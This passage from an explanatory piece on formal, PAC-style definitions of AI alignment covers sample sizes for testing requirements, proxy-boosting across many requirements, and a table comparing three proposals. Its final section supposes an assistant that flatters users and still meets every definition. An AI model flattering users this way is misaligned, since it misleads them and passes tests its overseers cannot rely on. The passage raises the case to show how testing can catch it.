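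A margin of 0.05 is far too wide for some requirements. If the loss is the probability of a collision in a hazard, a tester would hardly be satisfied to know it is less than 5 percentage points above the limit. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the number of situations per requirement from 139 to 346,574, for a total of about 42 million.

The tests also depend on which requirements are sampled. If one requirement in 1,000 concerns a catastrophic failure, 120 draws miss it about 89 per cent of the time. Aligned-PAC prevents frequent situations from outweighing rare ones only if whoever chooses the distribution gives the rare ones enough weight.

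### Training for many requirements at once

A learner that minimizes the average loss over all requirements may fail to meet some of them. Suppose there are two requirements, each with a loss limit of 0.25. Model A has losses of 0 and 0.40, and model B has losses of 0.20 and 0.22. A has the lower average, 0.20 against 0.21, but only B meets both requirements.

*Proxy-boosting* addresses this by changing the weights of the requirements. It starts with equal weights and trains a model to minimize the weighted average loss. It then tests the model on fresh situations, raises the weight of the requirements on which the model did badly relative to the limit, and trains again. In the example, the first round produces model A. Once the second requirement has more than about 53 per cent of the weight, the next round produces model B.

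After many rounds, the method returns the whole collection of models and uses a random one each time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this collection probably meets all *n* training requirements, given two assumptions. Some single model must meet almost every requirement with room to spare, and each round of training must come close to the lowest possible weighted loss. If ρ is the room to spare minus the training error, the number of rounds needed is at most about

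32 ln((*n* + 1)/δ)/ρ².

For 1,000 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this means training about 31,700 models. Doubling the number of requirements adds only about 2,200 more. The guarantee applies to the average over the collection, so individual models may still violate a requirement badly. If one model in 100 always crashed in a hazard and the others never did, the collection would have a collision rate of 1 per cent.

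The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must train on before it will probably meet most of the others. A fixed model is much easier to test, because its developers chose it before the tester drew new requirements.

The earlier bound for finite classes gives a partial answer if we replace the mushrooms with requirements. Suppose we could measure every loss exactly, and the model can be described in a billion bits. If it meets all the training requirements, about 14 billion of them would be enough to conclude that it probably violates at most 5 per cent of the rest, but nobody can write that many. A useful theory would have to explain when meeting some requirements makes a model likely to meet others. We don't yet know of a quantity like the VC dimension or the alignment dimension that we could use to explain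 this for Aligned-PAC in general.

Every guarantee in the framework also assumes that the distribution of requirements represents what people want. Even a long list can misrepresent this if it contains many near-duplicates. If 960 of 1,000 equally weighted requirements are about politeness and 40 are about safety, a model can violate all 40 and still meet a standard that allows 5 per cent violations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could help write requirements and look for missing ones, but they warn that it might overlook the same things as the model under test.

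### What each definition takes for granted

The symbols ε and δ have different meanings in the three proposals, and other researchers use them in still other ways. In *Position*, for example, ε describes how well a system represents diverse human values, and δ describes its robustness to attacks and changes in distribution.

| | Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Nayebi | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua |
|---|---|---|---|
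| ε limits | the welfare lost | the difference between two agents' ratings | the share of requirements badly violated, or the error in estimating the gap |
| δ limits | the chance that planning goes wrong | the chance that the agents still disagree | the chance that the test misleads |
| Takes as given | measurable welfare and an accurate world model | rational, honest, cooperative agents | a faithful distribution of requirements |

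An assistant that flatters its users could satisfy any of these definitions. If people enjoy flattery and report high utilities, flattery increases measured welfare. The user and the assistant may sincerely agree that a flattering answer is good. The assistant also passes every test of its requirements if nobody thought to include a requirement that flattery violates.

This failure is easiest to correct under Aligned-PAC, because a developer who notices the flattery can add a requirement against it without first deciding what welfare is. But adding the requirement changes the distribution of requirements. The old certificate does not cover the new distribution, so the tester has to draw a fresh sample.
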